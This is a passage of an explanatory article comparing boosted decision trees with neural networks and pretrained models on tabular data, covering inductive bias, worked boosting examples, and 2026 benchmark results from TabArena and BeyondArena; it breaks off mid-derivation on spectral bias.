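# Boosted trees against neural networks on tabular data, and what the contest shows about inductive bias

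## What are tabular data, boosted trees and inductive bias?

Tabular data are arranged in rows and columns, where each row is a case and each column records one property of the cases. A bank's table of loan applicants might have columns for age, income, postcode, years in the current job and whether the applicant repaid. Machine learning on such a table means predicting one column (the target) from the others (the features) for rows where the target is still unknown. The task is regression when the target is a number, such as a house price, and classification when it is a category, such as repaid or not.

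Ensembles of decision trees compete for this work with neural networks, the technology behind image recognition and chatbots. For years, tree ensembles matched or beat networks on tables, while networks became the standard method for images, speech and text. Only recently have networks pretrained on many tables overtaken tree ensembles on much of this work. Both kinds of method are flexible enough to fit almost any set of training rows very closely, so the difference between them must lie in what they predict for rows outside the training set. Researchers call the source of that difference inductive bias.

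### Why a table is not an image

An image is also a grid of numbers, and you can write it as a table row with one column per pixel. But the pixels all measure the same thing, brightness or colour, at different places, and neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Network designers exploit both facts. An edge detector that works in one corner of a photograph will work in the others, so the network can reuse the same weights everywhere.

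The columns of a table can hold different kinds of information. Age is measured in years and income in currency, while a postcode is a label whose digits don't measure anything. Swapping two columns loses no information, whereas shuffling the pixels of a photograph destroys the picture. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) required the columns of each dataset in their benchmark to be "features of different nature". This ruled out images and recordings in which every column is the same signal from a different sensor. They add that each column of a table typically has its own meaning, as its name shows, and that tables tend to be small and to contain extreme values.

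### How a decision tree predicts

A decision tree is a set of nested yes-or-no questions, each about a single feature. *Decision Trees*, a page in the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, shows one for a table of iris flowers. The first question is whether the petal is at most 0.80 cm wide. If it is, the flower belongs to the first of three species. If not, the other two are separated by whether the petal is at most 1.75 cm wide.

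To find a question, the algorithm goes through every feature and every threshold halfway between two neighbouring values of that feature. It divides the rows at the threshold and measures how mixed the targets are on each side. For regression the usual measure, H, is the mean squared distance of the targets from their own group's mean. If n_L of the n rows fall to the left and n_R to the right, the score of the split is

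G = (n_L / n) · H_L + (n_R / n) · H_R

and the algorithm keeps the feature and threshold with the lowest G. It then repeats the search inside each half until it reaches a limit, such as a maximum depth or a minimum number of rows. The groups at the end are the leaves. A new row that lands in a leaf receives a constant prediction, the mean target of the training rows there, or in classification the share of each class. The search is greedy, in that it takes the best split available now even if a worse one would have paid off later, because an exact search for the best whole tree is computationally out of reach.

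Since a split only compares values within one column, it makes no difference whether income is in euros or in thousands of euros. The tree's prediction is constant within each leaf and jumps at each threshold. Single trees are also unstable, meaning that a small change in the data can produce a quite different tree. This is one reason practitioners combine many trees.

### Gradient boosting, with two rounds by hand

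*Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 2001) set out gradient boosting, the standard way of adding trees together. Suppose the current model F predicts F(xᵢ) for a row whose target is yᵢ, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(yᵢ − F(xᵢ))². Gradient boosting treats the prediction F(xᵢ) itself as the quantity to adjust. The derivative of the loss with respect to F(xᵢ) is −(yᵢ − F(xᵢ)), so the loss falls fastest in the direction of the residual, yᵢ − F(xᵢ), which is the part of the target that the current prediction missed.

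Adding the residuals to the predictions would give a perfect fit at once, but only on the training rows, because a new row has no known residual. The algorithm therefore fits a small tree h to the residuals, which yields a value for every possible row, and adds a fraction ν of that tree to the model:

F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + ν · h_m(x)

The fraction ν is the learning rate. The starting model F₀ is the mean of the targets, the constant with the smallest squared error.

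Suppose a dataset has four rows, with x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and y = 0, 0, 10, 12, and we boost single-split trees with a learning rate of 0.5. The model starts by predicting the mean, 5.5, so the residuals are −5.5, −5.5, 4.5 and 6.5. Of the three possible thresholds, 2.5 leaves the smallest total squared error around the two leaf means, at 2, compared with 82.7 for 1.5 and 66.7 for 3.5. The first tree therefore splits at 2.5, with leaf values of −5.5 and +5.5. The model adds half of each leaf value to its prediction, which gives 2.75 on the left and 8.25 on the right. The next tree, fitted to the new residuals, splits at 2.5 again and moves the predictions to 1.375 and 9.625.

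| x | y | Start | Residual | After tree 1 | Residual | After tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.5 | −5.5 | 2.75 | −2.75 | 1.375 |
| 2 | 0 | 5.5 | −5.5 | 2.75 | −2.75 | 1.375 |
| 3 | 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 8.25 | 1.75 | 9.625 |
| 4 | 12 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 8.25 | 3.75 | 9.625 |

The sum of squared residuals falls from 123 to 32.25 and then to 9.56. The fourth tree is the first to split at 3.5, separating the targets 10 and 12, which have a smaller difference between them.

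Small steps usually predict better than full steps. In a simulation with 5,000 rows and ten features, Friedman found that the lowest error with full steps was 0.48 of the error of the best constant guess, reached after 15 trees. With a learning rate of 0.125, the lowest error was 0.32 of it, reached after 146 trees. He called the size of the effect a mystery.

For any other differentiable loss, the algorithm replaces the residual with the negative derivative of that loss with respect to the current prediction, so the same loop can handle classification or absolute error. scikit-learn's *Ensembles* explains that a tree of depth h can capture interactions among up to h features. A sum of single-split trees can therefore add an effect of age to an effect of income, but it cannot represent an income effect that holds only for young people. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the main programs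 for boosting.

A random forest, which Breiman (2001) introduced in *Random Forests*, grows each tree independently on a random resample of the rows and considers only a random subset of the features at each split. It then averages the trees' predictions or takes a vote. No tree corrects another, but combining them improves the predictions because their errors partly cancel.

### The multilayer perceptron

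The most basic neural network is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each of its units multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and an offset, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. This is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Every unit in a layer receives every output of the layer below, and the last layer gives the prediction. The default MLP of Grinsztajn and colleagues has four layers of 256 units, which gives it about 200,000 weights on a table with ten features.

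Training an MLP starts from random weights. The algorithm computes the loss on the training rows and its derivative with respect to each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. This is gradient descent. Boosting uses it too, but adjusts the predictions by adding a new tree at each step, rather than adjusting the weights in a fixed formula.

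One training step on the same four rows shows how a neural network learns differently from boosted trees. The smallest possible network is one unit without a ReLU, which predicts w·x + b. If it starts at w = 0 and b = 5.5, the derivative of the loss is −23 with respect to w and zero with respect to b. A learning rate of 0.01 moves w to 0.23, and the four predictions become 5.73, 5.96, 6.19 and 6.42. The sum of squared residuals falls from 123 to 114, but the predictions for the first two rows move away from their targets because all the rows share one weight. The first boosted tree lowered the predictions for one pair of rows and raised them for the other in a single step. A larger network can eventually do the same, since its ReLU units let it bend the line, but only through many small changes to shared weights.

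### What happens between two training points

Suppose the training data are two points, with targets of 0.5 at x = 0 and 2.5 at x = 2. A tree can split them only at the midpoint, so it predicts 0.5 for x ≤ 1 and 2.5 for x > 1. An MLP with ReLU units produces a continuous function made of straight pieces, so it has to pass through the values in between. The simplest such function is a straight line, which gives 1.5 at x = 1.

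The data do not force the line to be straight, however. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (2021) points out that when a network has far more units than there are data points, fitting the points implies little about its behaviour between two neighbours. That behaviour depends on how training selected the weights. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) shows that, for very wide networks with one hidden layer, gradient descent arrives at a function that passes through the points while keeping a weighted measure of its second derivative as small as possible. The second derivative measures how sharply a curve bends, so the result is a smooth curve called a spline.

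With equal weighting everywhere, the smoothest such curve through the four rows of the worked example is the natural cubic spline. It climbs steadily between x = 2 and x = 3, passing 4.85 at the halfway point, and dips to −1.2 at x = 1.5 although no training target is below zero. Given enough rounds, boosted trees predict 0 everywhere below 2.5 and 10 immediately above it. Both models fit all four rows. The spline is probably closer to the truth if the target is the temperature of a slowly heating room, while the trees are probably closer if it is a fee that applies from a fixed age.

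### Inductive bias

The four rows are not enough to determine which curve is right, so a learner needs some other basis for choosing. Mitchell (1980) called this bias in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Gordon and desJardins quote his definition of it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict agreement with the examples. It is now called inductive bias, and it means whatever makes a learner prefer some functions to others that fit the training data equally well.

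Mitchell argued that a learner without any bias cannot generalize at all. For example, a table with three yes-or-no features has eight possible rows, so there are 2⁸ = 256 functions that assign a yes-or-no target to every row. Five different training rows fix five of the targets and leave three open, so eight of the 256 functions still fit. For each unseen row, four of those eight give yes and four give no. A learner that treats all eight alike can recall the five training rows but has no basis for predicting the other three.

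A learner given three binary columns might consider only functions that are constant, or that copy or reverse a single column. There are eight such functions. If the target copies the first column, each of the other seven functions agrees with it on at most four of the eight possible rows. Any five different training rows therefore rule out those seven, and the learner gets the remaining three rows right. If the target depends on two columns together, the learner will make mistakes because none of the eight functions matches it. A bias helps to the extent that it matches the data, so a bias that works well for photographs may work badly for loan applications.

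A model's inductive bias has several sources. The most visible is the architecture, which determines the form of function the model can express. A tree builds step functions by splitting on one column at a time, while an MLP builds continuous functions from weighted mixtures of columns. The training procedure also contributes, even when the architecture is fixed. *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that the same kind of small network can either behave like a cubic spline or concentrate its bends at the data points where they are most needed for the fit, depending on its parameterization, normalization and initialization.

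Preprocessing is easier to overlook, but it can decide a comparison. Before training their networks, Grinsztajn and colleagues rescaled every feature so that its values followed a bell curve, which pulls in extreme values and spreads out crowded ones. A tree uses only the order of the values, so it would sort the training rows into the same groups either way, but for a network the rescaling changes which rows count as close together. In the benchmark paper *Beyond IID* (2026), the ranking of models changed depending on how the benchmark handled columns that identify groups of rows.

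The remaining source of inductive bias is other datasets. A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on many tables. It takes the training rows of a new table as context and predicts the missing targets without changing its weights, so much of its inductive bias comes from the tables it was pretrained on.

Comparing trees with networks thus means comparing several choices at once. When a network does worse, the cause may be the shape of its functions, the way gradient descent selects among them, or the scaling of the inputs. Identifying the cause requires an experiment that changes one of these while holding the others fixed.

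### Tuning and ensembling

Every method also has settings that training does not adjust, known as hyperparameters. For XGBoost, Grinsztajn and colleagues varied the maximum depth of a tree from 1 to 11 and the number of trees from 100 to 6,000. For the MLP, they varied the number of layers from 1 to 8 and the units per layer from 16 to 1,024. Tuning means searching such ranges for values that suit the dataset. The common method is random search, which draws many combinations at random, trains a model with each, and keeps the model that does best on validation rows, which are not used in training. If the search also uses the test rows, the chosen model's final score will be too high.

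On a small table, a single set of validation rows can give a misleading score, and cross-validation reduces that risk. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a continuously updated benchmark, divides the training rows into eight parts and trains each configuration eight times, leaving out a different part each time and scoring the model on it. For most methods, it tries one default configuration and 200 random ones. It averages the predictions of the eight models from each configuration, so that they form an ensemble. It then combines different configurations of the same method, weighting each according to how much it improves predictions on the validation rows.

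Averaging predictions helps when models err in different directions. If one model predicts 8 and another predicts 13 for a target of 10, their mean of 10.5 is closer than either. Some methods gain more than others from tuning and ensembling, so the best method at default settings may not be the best when tuned ensembles are compared.

### Three ways to choose the test rows

A benchmark score also depends on which rows are held out for testing. *Beyond IID* ties this choice to the intended use, with the example of two people working on the same table of card transactions. Alice wants to find past fraud for investigators to follow up. Her unlabelled cases come from the same historical pool as her labelled ones, so she can draw test rows at random. This is called an IID (independent and identically distributed) split, though strictly it only requires training and test rows to be interchangeable.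 Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens, so he needs a temporal split, in which every test row is later than every training row. With a random split, his model would learn from transactions later than the ones it is tested on, and he would overestimate its performance.

A grouped split puts all rows from one source in either the training set or the test set. It suits a model that will be used on sources absent from its training data, such as a new hospital or a new country. If rows from the same hospital were in both sets, a model could score well by learning patterns specific to that hospital that wouldn't help at a new one.

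## Do boosted trees still win?

Boosted trees no longer win on the standard benchmarks. As of late 2026, pretrained networks hold the top places by a wide margin, and the best network trained from scratch finishes slightly ahead of the best boosted trees with the same tuning. The main exceptions are very large tables and tables whose test rows come from groups not seen in training. In a mid-2026 comparison, models trained from scratch still beat pretrained ones on both kinds of table, but those models included tuned networks as well as trees.

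Five years earlier the answer was close to a plain yes. It changed partly because neural networks improved and partly because researchers changed how they compared them with boosted trees.

### The benchmarks that favoured trees

By 2021 several groups had published neural networks designed for tables, usually reporting that they beat boosted trees. In *Tabular Data: Deep Learning Is Not All You Need*, Shwartz-Ziv and Armon (2021) checked such results by running XGBoost against four of the networks on 11 datasets, most of them from the papers that introduced those networks. A network tended to do well on the datasets from its own paper and worse on the others, where XGBoost usually beat it. Combining XGBoost with the networks gave the best predictions, which suggests that the two kinds of model made different mistakes.

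A year later, Grinsztajn and colleagues chose their datasets by explicit rules. They required columns of different kinds and excluded tables with very few rows, tables with too many features for their number of rows, and time-ordered data. They also dropped datasets on which a very simple model did nearly as well as a strong one, and datasets whose target follows from fixed rules, such as the value of a poker hand. This left 45 datasets, and they capped the training sets at 10,000 rows. Each model got about 400 steps of random search per dataset, so a lack of tuning was unlikely to explain a poor result. Tree ensembles still outperformed the networks, with short or long searches and with or without categorical columns.

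*When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh et al., 2023) compared 19 algorithms on 176 datasets to find out how much the choice between trees and networks matters. It mattered little on a large share of the datasets, because either the best tree model and the best network scored almost the same, or light tuning of a boosted-tree model gained more than switching to a network would have. Where the two did differ, trees had the advantage on irregular tables, especially those with skewed or heavy-tailed features such as income, where a few people earn hundreds of times the median. One enormous income can dominate the weighted sums inside a network, but it does not distort a tree's splits. However, the finding is a correlation across datasets, and other properties of irregular tables may explain the advantage.

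The reliability of these three studies depends on their datasets, which Erickson and colleagues reviewed when they built TabArena. By their count, only 1 of the 11 datasets used by Shwartz-Ziv and Armon met TabArena's criteria, along with 12 of the 47 used by Grinsztajn and colleagues and 13 of the 196 used by McElfresh and colleagues. They usually rejected a dataset because it duplicated another, came from images or other non-tabular sources, or did not pose a real prediction task. All three studies also chose model settings using a single set of validation rows, and none ensembled several configurations of the same model. The lack of ensembling probably hurt the networks more than the trees, judging by TabArena's results.

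### How TabArena keeps score

Erickson and colleagues went through 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51. Each comes from a real application and has between 500 and 250,000 training rows. All 51 also suit a random split, so the ranking covers only IID data.

The benchmark splits each dataset's rows into three parts, trains the model on two and tests it on the third, rotating until each part has served as the test set. It repeats this ten times on datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows and three times on larger ones, because chance affects results on small datasets more. The error measure for regression is the root mean squared error. For two classes, it is based on the ROC AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For more than two classes, it is the log-loss, which penalizes a model for assigning low probability to the true class.

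Errors on different datasets have different units, so TabArena combines them with Elo ratings, a system from chess. Every pair of models plays a match on every dataset, and the lower error wins. The ratings are fitted so that a model rated R_A beats a model rated R_B with probability

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A 400-point lead corresponds to winning ten matches out of eleven, and a 65-point lead to winning about 59%. The scale has no natural zero, so Erickson and colleagues fixed the rating of a random forest with default settings at 1,000.

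Elo counts wins and ignores their size. A model that always wins by a hair gets the same rating as one that always wins by half. TabArena therefore also reports improvability, the percentage by which the best model's error on a dataset is lower than the error of the model in question:

improvability = (error − lowest error) / error · 100%

If a model's error is 0.20 and the best model's is 0.18, its improvability is 10%. The benchmark averages this over all datasets, and lower is better.

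TabArena's first results, in 2025, already contradicted the older verdict that boosted trees win. The best networks trained from scratch matched or beat boosted trees once both were tuned and ensembled. Pretrained networks did best on small tables, but two of the three then available could not run on every dataset. One of them, TabPFNv2, accepted at most 10,000 training rows.

### The leaderboard in October 2026

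In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) give the full October 2026 leaderboards of TabArena and of BeyondArena, the benchmark introduced in *Beyond IID*. They work for the Beijing company Bairong, and the pretrained model they present ranks eleventh of 99 entries on TabArena, so they had little reason to overstate the results of the models above it. The table below shows the highest-rated model of each kind from these leaderboards. The pretrained models run at default settings, and the others are tuned and ensembled.

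| Benchmark and subset | Best pretrained network | Best network trained from scratch | Best boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabArena, all 51 datasets | Kumo-Tabular, 1,957 | RealMLP, 1,476 | LightGBM, 1,411 |
| TabArena, 38 classification | LimiX-2, 1,929 | RealMLP, 1,464 | LightGBM, 1,416 |
| TabArena, 13 regression | Kumo-Tabular, 2,395 | RealMLP, 1,670 | CatBoost, 1,521 |
| BeyondArena, 98 classification | Kumo-Tabular, 1,405 | RealMLP, 1,206 | CatBoost, 1,169 |
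| BeyondArena, 44 regression | Kumo-Tabular, 1,498 | RealMLP, 1,274 | CatBoost, 1,182 |

Ratings can be compared only within a row, because each subset has its own matches. BeyondArena also assigns the rating of 1,000 to a different model, XGBoost with default settings.

The order is the same in every row, but the gaps vary widely. On all of TabArena, Kumo-Tabular's rating implies that it beats LightGBM on about 96% of datasets, while the rating of RealMLP, an MLP with improved preprocessing and training, implies about 59%. Improvability shows a similar pattern, at 4.4% for Kumo-Tabular, 15.1% for RealMLP and 17.1% for LightGBM. Networks therefore have a narrow lead in the comparison that occupied researchers in 2022, between trees and networks trained on the same table, and the much larger gain came from pretraining.

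The order at the top of the list is less certain than the gap below it. Kumo-Tabular's rating has an error range of about 100 points downwards and 160 upwards, which easily includes LimiX-2's 1,948. The ranges are wider on the regression subset, which has only 13 datasets. Some models' ratings also partly reflect another model's results. FTFM scores 1,707 on classification, but its regression entry matches the default random forest in every column, as happens when a benchmark fills in missing results.

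Pretrained networks may have seen some of the test data, but this cannot explain their whole lead. Many public datasets circulate online, so the problem could affect a model pretrained on real tables. Cheng and colleagues pretrained TabAbax entirely on artificial tables, and it scores 1,676, which is 200 points more than RealMLP. Developers can still overfit to a benchmark indirectly, by keeping the design choices that raise their model's rating on it.

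Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on a pretrained model that the company sells, tests the model on TALENT, a collection of 300 datasets. After removing 26 that developers had used to build earlier models, the company found that TabPFN-3 had the best average rank on the remaining 274. It also came first in regression, two-class and many-class problems when each was ranked separately. TALENT is broader than TabArena but less carefully selected, as only 39 of its 300 datasets met the criteria of Erickson and colleagues. Pretrained networks lead on both collections despite their very different selection rules, so the lead is unlikely to depend on TabArena's choice of 51 datasets.

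### How much tuning and ensembling change the order

The comparison between trees and networks trained from scratch depends heavily on effort. These are the TabArena ratings for all 51 datasets, from the October tables of Cheng and colleagues. TabM trains many slightly different versions of an MLP at once.

| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 1,220 | 1,406 | 1,476 |
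| TabM | 1,284 | 1,372 | 1,422 |
| LightGBM | 1,184 | 1,368 | 1,411 |
| CatBoost | 1,361 | 1,389 | 1,400 |
| XGBoost | 1,209 | 1,336 | 1,359 |

At default settings, CatBoost is 141 points ahead of RealMLP. Tuning puts RealMLP ahead by 17 points, which is close to a tie, and ensembling widens its lead to 76. Tuning and ensembling together add 256 points to RealMLP's score but only 39 to CatBoost's, so the winner depends on whether a study uses default settings or ensembles every model.

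This makes it hard to say how much networks have improved since 2022. Grinsztajn and colleagues tuned their models but did not ensemble them, so the middle column of the table is the closest match to their procedure. Trees and networks are almost level in that column, whereas trees were clearly ahead in 2022. Better network designs are the most likely cause of that part of the change, although the datasets also differ. The rest of RealMLP's lead over CatBoost comes from ensembling.

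LightGBM gains 227 points from tuning, more than CatBoost does, so boosted trees can be sensitive to their settings. CatBoost starts strong partly because its defaults suit the datasets well, not only because it uses trees.

Table size also affects the order, but more data did not help the networks against trees. In the TabArena results that Prior Labs published in May 2026, tuned and ensembled RealMLP led CatBoost by 120 points on the 36 datasets with at most 10,000 training rows. On the 15 larger ones, with up to 100,000 rows, it led by only 20 points, well within the error range.

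The improvability of tuned and ensembled LightGBM rose from 13.6% in May to 17.1% in October. Its errors were presumably the same, but newer pretrained models had lowered the best error on many datasets.

### Beyond random splits

BeyondArena covers the cases that TabArena leaves out. It reviewed 1,128 datasets and kept 142, which have between 100 and 1 million training rows. Most of the rejected datasets were duplicates, did not represent a real application, or did not come from a prediction task. BeyondArena chose a random, temporal or grouped split for each dataset based on the dataset's intended use.

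*Beyond IID* compares 11 models on these datasets. Eight are conventional:

- a linear model, a random forest and a more randomized variant of the random forest
- XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost
- the networks RealMLP and TabM

The other three, TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT, are pretrained. Tuning for the conventional models was limited to 25 random configurations, far fewer than the 200 in TabArena. The pretrained models ran at their default settings.

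Pretrained models did significantly better than every conventional model on 50% of the datasets. On another 20%, at least one of them matched the best conventional model. On the remaining 30% (42 datasets), they clearly lost. The first two figures are for the pretrained models as a group, and no single model did as well, so a user who had to choose one in advance could not expect to win on half the datasets. TabICLv2 ranked first on 19% and TabPFN-2.6 on 10.5%.

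On average, pretrained models trailed on temporal, grouped, large and high-dimensional tables, and on tables containing a categorical column with more than 50 categories. These properties overlap, so a model that performed poorly only on large tables would appear to have trouble with all of them. Of the temporal datasets, 57% had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. The figures were 35% and 4% for high-dimensional tables, and 43% and 8% for tables with many-valued categories.

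To separate the causes, the developers fitted a linear model that used all these properties together to predict the rank of the best pretrained network on each dataset. Only two properties were significant: having more than 100,000 training rows and using a grouped split. Temporal order had no clear effect once the analysis accounted for size. But with 142 datasets spread over so many categories, the analysis could have missed a moderate effect, so temporal data may still hurt the performance of pretrained networks.

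TabPFN-2.6 and TabDPT did not run on the large tables, so the developers filled in the score of a default random forest for both. TabDPT looks up a separate set of training rows for each prediction, and a table with a million rows would have required 8 million passes through the network. The developers repeated the analysis on the 22 datasets with more than 100,000 training rows, using only models that could run there, including the newer TabPFN-3. TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 still fell far behind, so the substituted scores do not explain the gap for these two models.

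*Beyond IID* attributes the lead on large and grouped tables to "traditional tree-based and deep learning models" together. It also singles out RealMLP as gaining substantially from tuning and ensembling. Over the whole benchmark, tuned and ensembled RealMLP is ahead of the best boosted trees in both classification and regression. These exceptions therefore show an advantage for models fitted to the data at hand, but not for trees in particular.

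In June, the pretrained models in the paper trailed RealMLP on the full BeyondArena benchmark. In October, 11 newer pretrained models rated above it on the classification datasets and eight on the regression datasets. But most of BeyondArena's datasets are neither large nor grouped, so a model can reach the top by winning on those. The overall ratings therefore don't show whether the newest models have caught up on large datasets or on grouped ones.

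### The dispute over large tables

Prior Labs reached the opposite conclusion about large tables. It reports that on tables with up to a million training rows, TabPFN-3 beats boosted trees tuned for eight hours. But the same model fell far behind in BeyondArena.

| | BeyondArena, large tables | Prior Labs' own benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 22 | 13 |
| Training rows | 100,000 to 1 million | 100,000 to 1 million |
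| Features | some tables with more than 100 | up to 200 |
| Splits | according to the intended use | random for 9 datasets, temporal for 4 |
| Opponents | trees, RealMLP and TabM | boosted trees and TabICLv2 |
| Tuning of opponents | 25 configurations | 8 hours |
| Result for TabPFN-3 | far behind | first, but not significantly ahead of all tuned trees |

The most important difference may be that BeyondArena included a tuned MLP and Prior Labs did not. If RealMLP and TabM account for much of the gap in BeyondArena, TabPFN-3 could be roughly level with boosted trees on large tables and still perform worse than the best conventional model.

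The appendix of the TabPFN-3 report also supports a weaker claim than its summary makes. On the nine classification datasets, TabPFN-3 had the best average rank, at 2.11, but its lead over tuned XGBoost and tuned CatBoost was not statistically significant. On the four regression datasets, it did not differ significantly from any of the three tuned boosting programs, or even from CatBoost at default settings. With so few datasets, a real advantage could easily fail to reach significance. The data support the claim that TabPFN-3 performs about as well as tuned trees on tables of this kind, without needing the eight hours.

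The choice of datasets also favoured TabPFN-3, because Prior Labs selected tables with fewer than 200 features, the range it had designed the model for. The network condenses each row into a fixed number of values before comparing rows, and the company acknowledges that this can become a bottleneck when a table has many rows and many features. None of the 13 datasets has a grouped split, so the test provides no evidence about BeyondArena's other exception.

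Prior Labs also tested TabPFN-3 on 14 large datasets from TALENT, where it again had the best average rank. That collection includes the poker-hand dataset, whose target follows from the rules of the game. Both TabArena and BeyondArena exclude this kind of data.

Both sides have commercial interests. Prior Labs sells access to TabPFN-3, and its report is also a product announcement. But *Beyond IID* also has four authors affiliated with Prior Labs, all of whom the TabPFN-3 report lists among the people who developed and deployed the model. Another author helped create both RealMLP and TabICLv2. The poor result for TabPFN-3 on large tables is more credible because it comes partly from people with a stake in the model's success, rather than from a competitor. BeyondArena also has more large datasets and a wider range of competing models. On present evidence, its results on large tables are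 better supported than those in the TabPFN-3 report, at least for the models of mid-2026.

### Training cost and prediction speed

The best choice of model depends on accuracy and on how much time and money training and prediction take. Prior Labs gives median times on TabArena, in seconds per 1,000 rows.

| Model | Elo | Training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 1,677 | 2.31 | 0.74 |
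| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 1,514 | 2,951 | 11.99 |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,438 | 417 | 2.64 |
| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1,420 | 1,658 | 0.65 |
| CatBoost, default | 1,371 | 6.83 | 0.08 |
| LightGBM, default | 1,189 | 1.96 | 0.14 |

TabPFN-3 is more accurate than tuned and ensembled LightGBM and needs about 1/180 of the training time. The comparison is somewhat tilted in TabPFN-3's favor, because it ran on a GPU, while TabArena's original tests ran the boosting programs on eight CPU cores. The comparison also leaves out pretraining. Cheng and colleagues estimate that pretraining their own, smaller model takes roughly 2,700 to 3,500 GPU hours. However, a developer does this only once, and every later user benefits.

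For prediction, though, boosted trees can be faster. Default CatBoost takes about a ninth of the time TabPFN-3 does and needs no graphics processor. A pretrained model has to process the training rows whenever it predicts, so prediction takes more computation as the table grows, whereas a conventional model no longer needs those rows once it has condensed them into splits or weights.

TabPFN-3 reduces this computation by storing the intermediate results for the training rows. For a table with a million rows, the store takes about 107 seconds to build on a high-end graphics processor and fills about 7 gigabytes. The model normally averages eight such runs, each with its own store. Once the results are stored, a prediction takes between 0.1 and 3 milliseconds per row in batches of 100. This is fast enough for many uses, but a bank that must score each transaction on ordinary servers may still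 prefer trees.

To get round the problem, Prior Labs also offers software that can train a small MLP or a tree ensemble to imitate TabPFN-3 on a particular dataset. The company reports that the copy keeps most of the accuracy and predicts in under a millisecond on an ordinary processor. The predictions of a tree ensemble trained this way come largely from a pretrained network.

### Inductive bias, or limits of compute and context?

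Trees predict faster because each prediction takes fewer operations. This is an engineering advantage and has no bearing on which functions a learning algorithm tends to fit.

The gap on large tables is also weak evidence about inductive bias. It probably arises partly because these tables are larger than those used to pretrain the networks. According to Cheng and colleagues, the last stage of TabICLv2's pretraining used tables with at most 60,000 rows, so a table with a million rows is more than 16 times larger than any it was trained on. Compute limits also hampered TabICLv2 in BeyondArena. It normally averages several predictions there, but the developers had to use only one on the five largest datasets. Statistically, a gap is also expected because pretraining on other tables helps most when the new table has few rows, and less when the data nearly determine the answer.

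One result from Prior Labs suggests that table size alone doesn't explain the gap in BeyondArena. The company cut four datasets with at least a million training rows to 100,000, 250,000 and 500,000 rows. If long contexts were the whole problem, TabPFN-3 should have done worse against the other models as the tables grew, but it kept the highest average score at every size. However, the test covered only four datasets and again included no tuned networks. Repeating it with RealMLP included would show whether the gap widens gradually as rows are added.

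The gap on grouped tables is harder to explain by compute, because it remained after the analysis accounted for size. One possible cause is tuning, which selected the conventional models' settings by how well they predicted for groups held out of training. This might have favoured patterns that hold in new groups, and the pretrained models were not tuned this way. BeyondArena tested a version of this idea by using random validation splits instead. The models did slightly worse on average, but their ranking did not change, so the type of validation split does not account for the gap.

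Preprocessing may account for part of the gap. When each row of a grouped table has its own target, BeyondArena removes the column that identifies the group, to keep models from memorizing groups. Leaving the column in changed the ranking considerably. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.43, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. TabPFN-2.6 improved substantially, and *Beyond IID* concludes that the benchmark understates its performance. Any gap that remains after better preprocessing may reflect a real difference in inductive bias, for instance because the pretraining tables rarely required predictions for new groups. Even then, the difference would be between pretrained models and models fitted to one table, which include both tuned networks and trees.

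The strongest remaining evidence for a bias specific to trees is how well they do before tuning. In Prior Labs' results for the 15 larger TabArena datasets, default CatBoost was rated 296 points above default RealMLP, although the two were nearly level after tuning and ensembling. Trees may need less adjustment because their assumptions already suit typical tables. Carefully chosen defaults could also explain CatBoost's lead. LightGBM, which also uses boosted trees, was rated slightly below RealMLP on the same datasets when both used their defaults, which suggests that the choice of defaults matters. Leaderboards cannot separate these explanations because the models differ in architecture, training and preprocessing at once.

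## Do networks lose because the target functions are irregular?

Irregular targets probably explain only part of the lead that trees once held. Grinsztajn and colleagues explained their benchmark results by proposing that the target functions of real tables contain many jumps and thresholds, and that a tree can reproduce a jump with one split while a network smooths it over. Researchers still take this hypothesis seriously. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias* (2025), which experiments with activation functions learned from the data, lists tabular prediction among the tasks that may need sharp transitions.

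Some jumps come from rules, such as a tax rate that changes at a fixed income or a pension that starts at a fixed age. Because of the pension, two people aged 64 and 65 can have very different incomes even if they match in every other column. Jumps also arise when the numbers in a column are really labels. *Closing the Gap on Tabular Data with Fourier and Implicit Categorical Features* (Dragoi, Gogianu and Burceanu, 2026) gives the example of a table of eye movements from people looking for sentences relevant to a query. One column holds the assignment number, and assignment 12 need not resemble assignments 11 and 13.

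Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a random forest and an MLP, both at default settings, on the two most important features of a dataset called electricity. The forest classified 85% of the test rows correctly and the MLP 80%. The forest's predictions followed irregular changes along the date column that the MLP missed. The researchers reported that it was hard, though not impossible, to find MLP settings that captured these changes. However, a detailed pattern along a date column helps only if the test rows come from the same dates as the training rows, so a temporal split might have removed the forest's advantage.

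### Why gradient descent learns rapid variation late

The hypothesis relies on spectral bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to fit slowly varying parts of a function before rapidly varying ones. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, demonstrated it with a target made of ten sine waves, with 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles between x = 0 and x = 1. They trained a six-layer ReLU network on 200 evenly spaced points and tracked how much of each wave it had learned. The network learned the slower waves first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest.

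Two training rows are enough to show why. Suppose their features are similar, so that a step that raises one prediction by 1 also raises the other by 0.9, because both depend on the same weights. If r₁ and r₂ are the errors on the two rows, very small training steps change them at the rates

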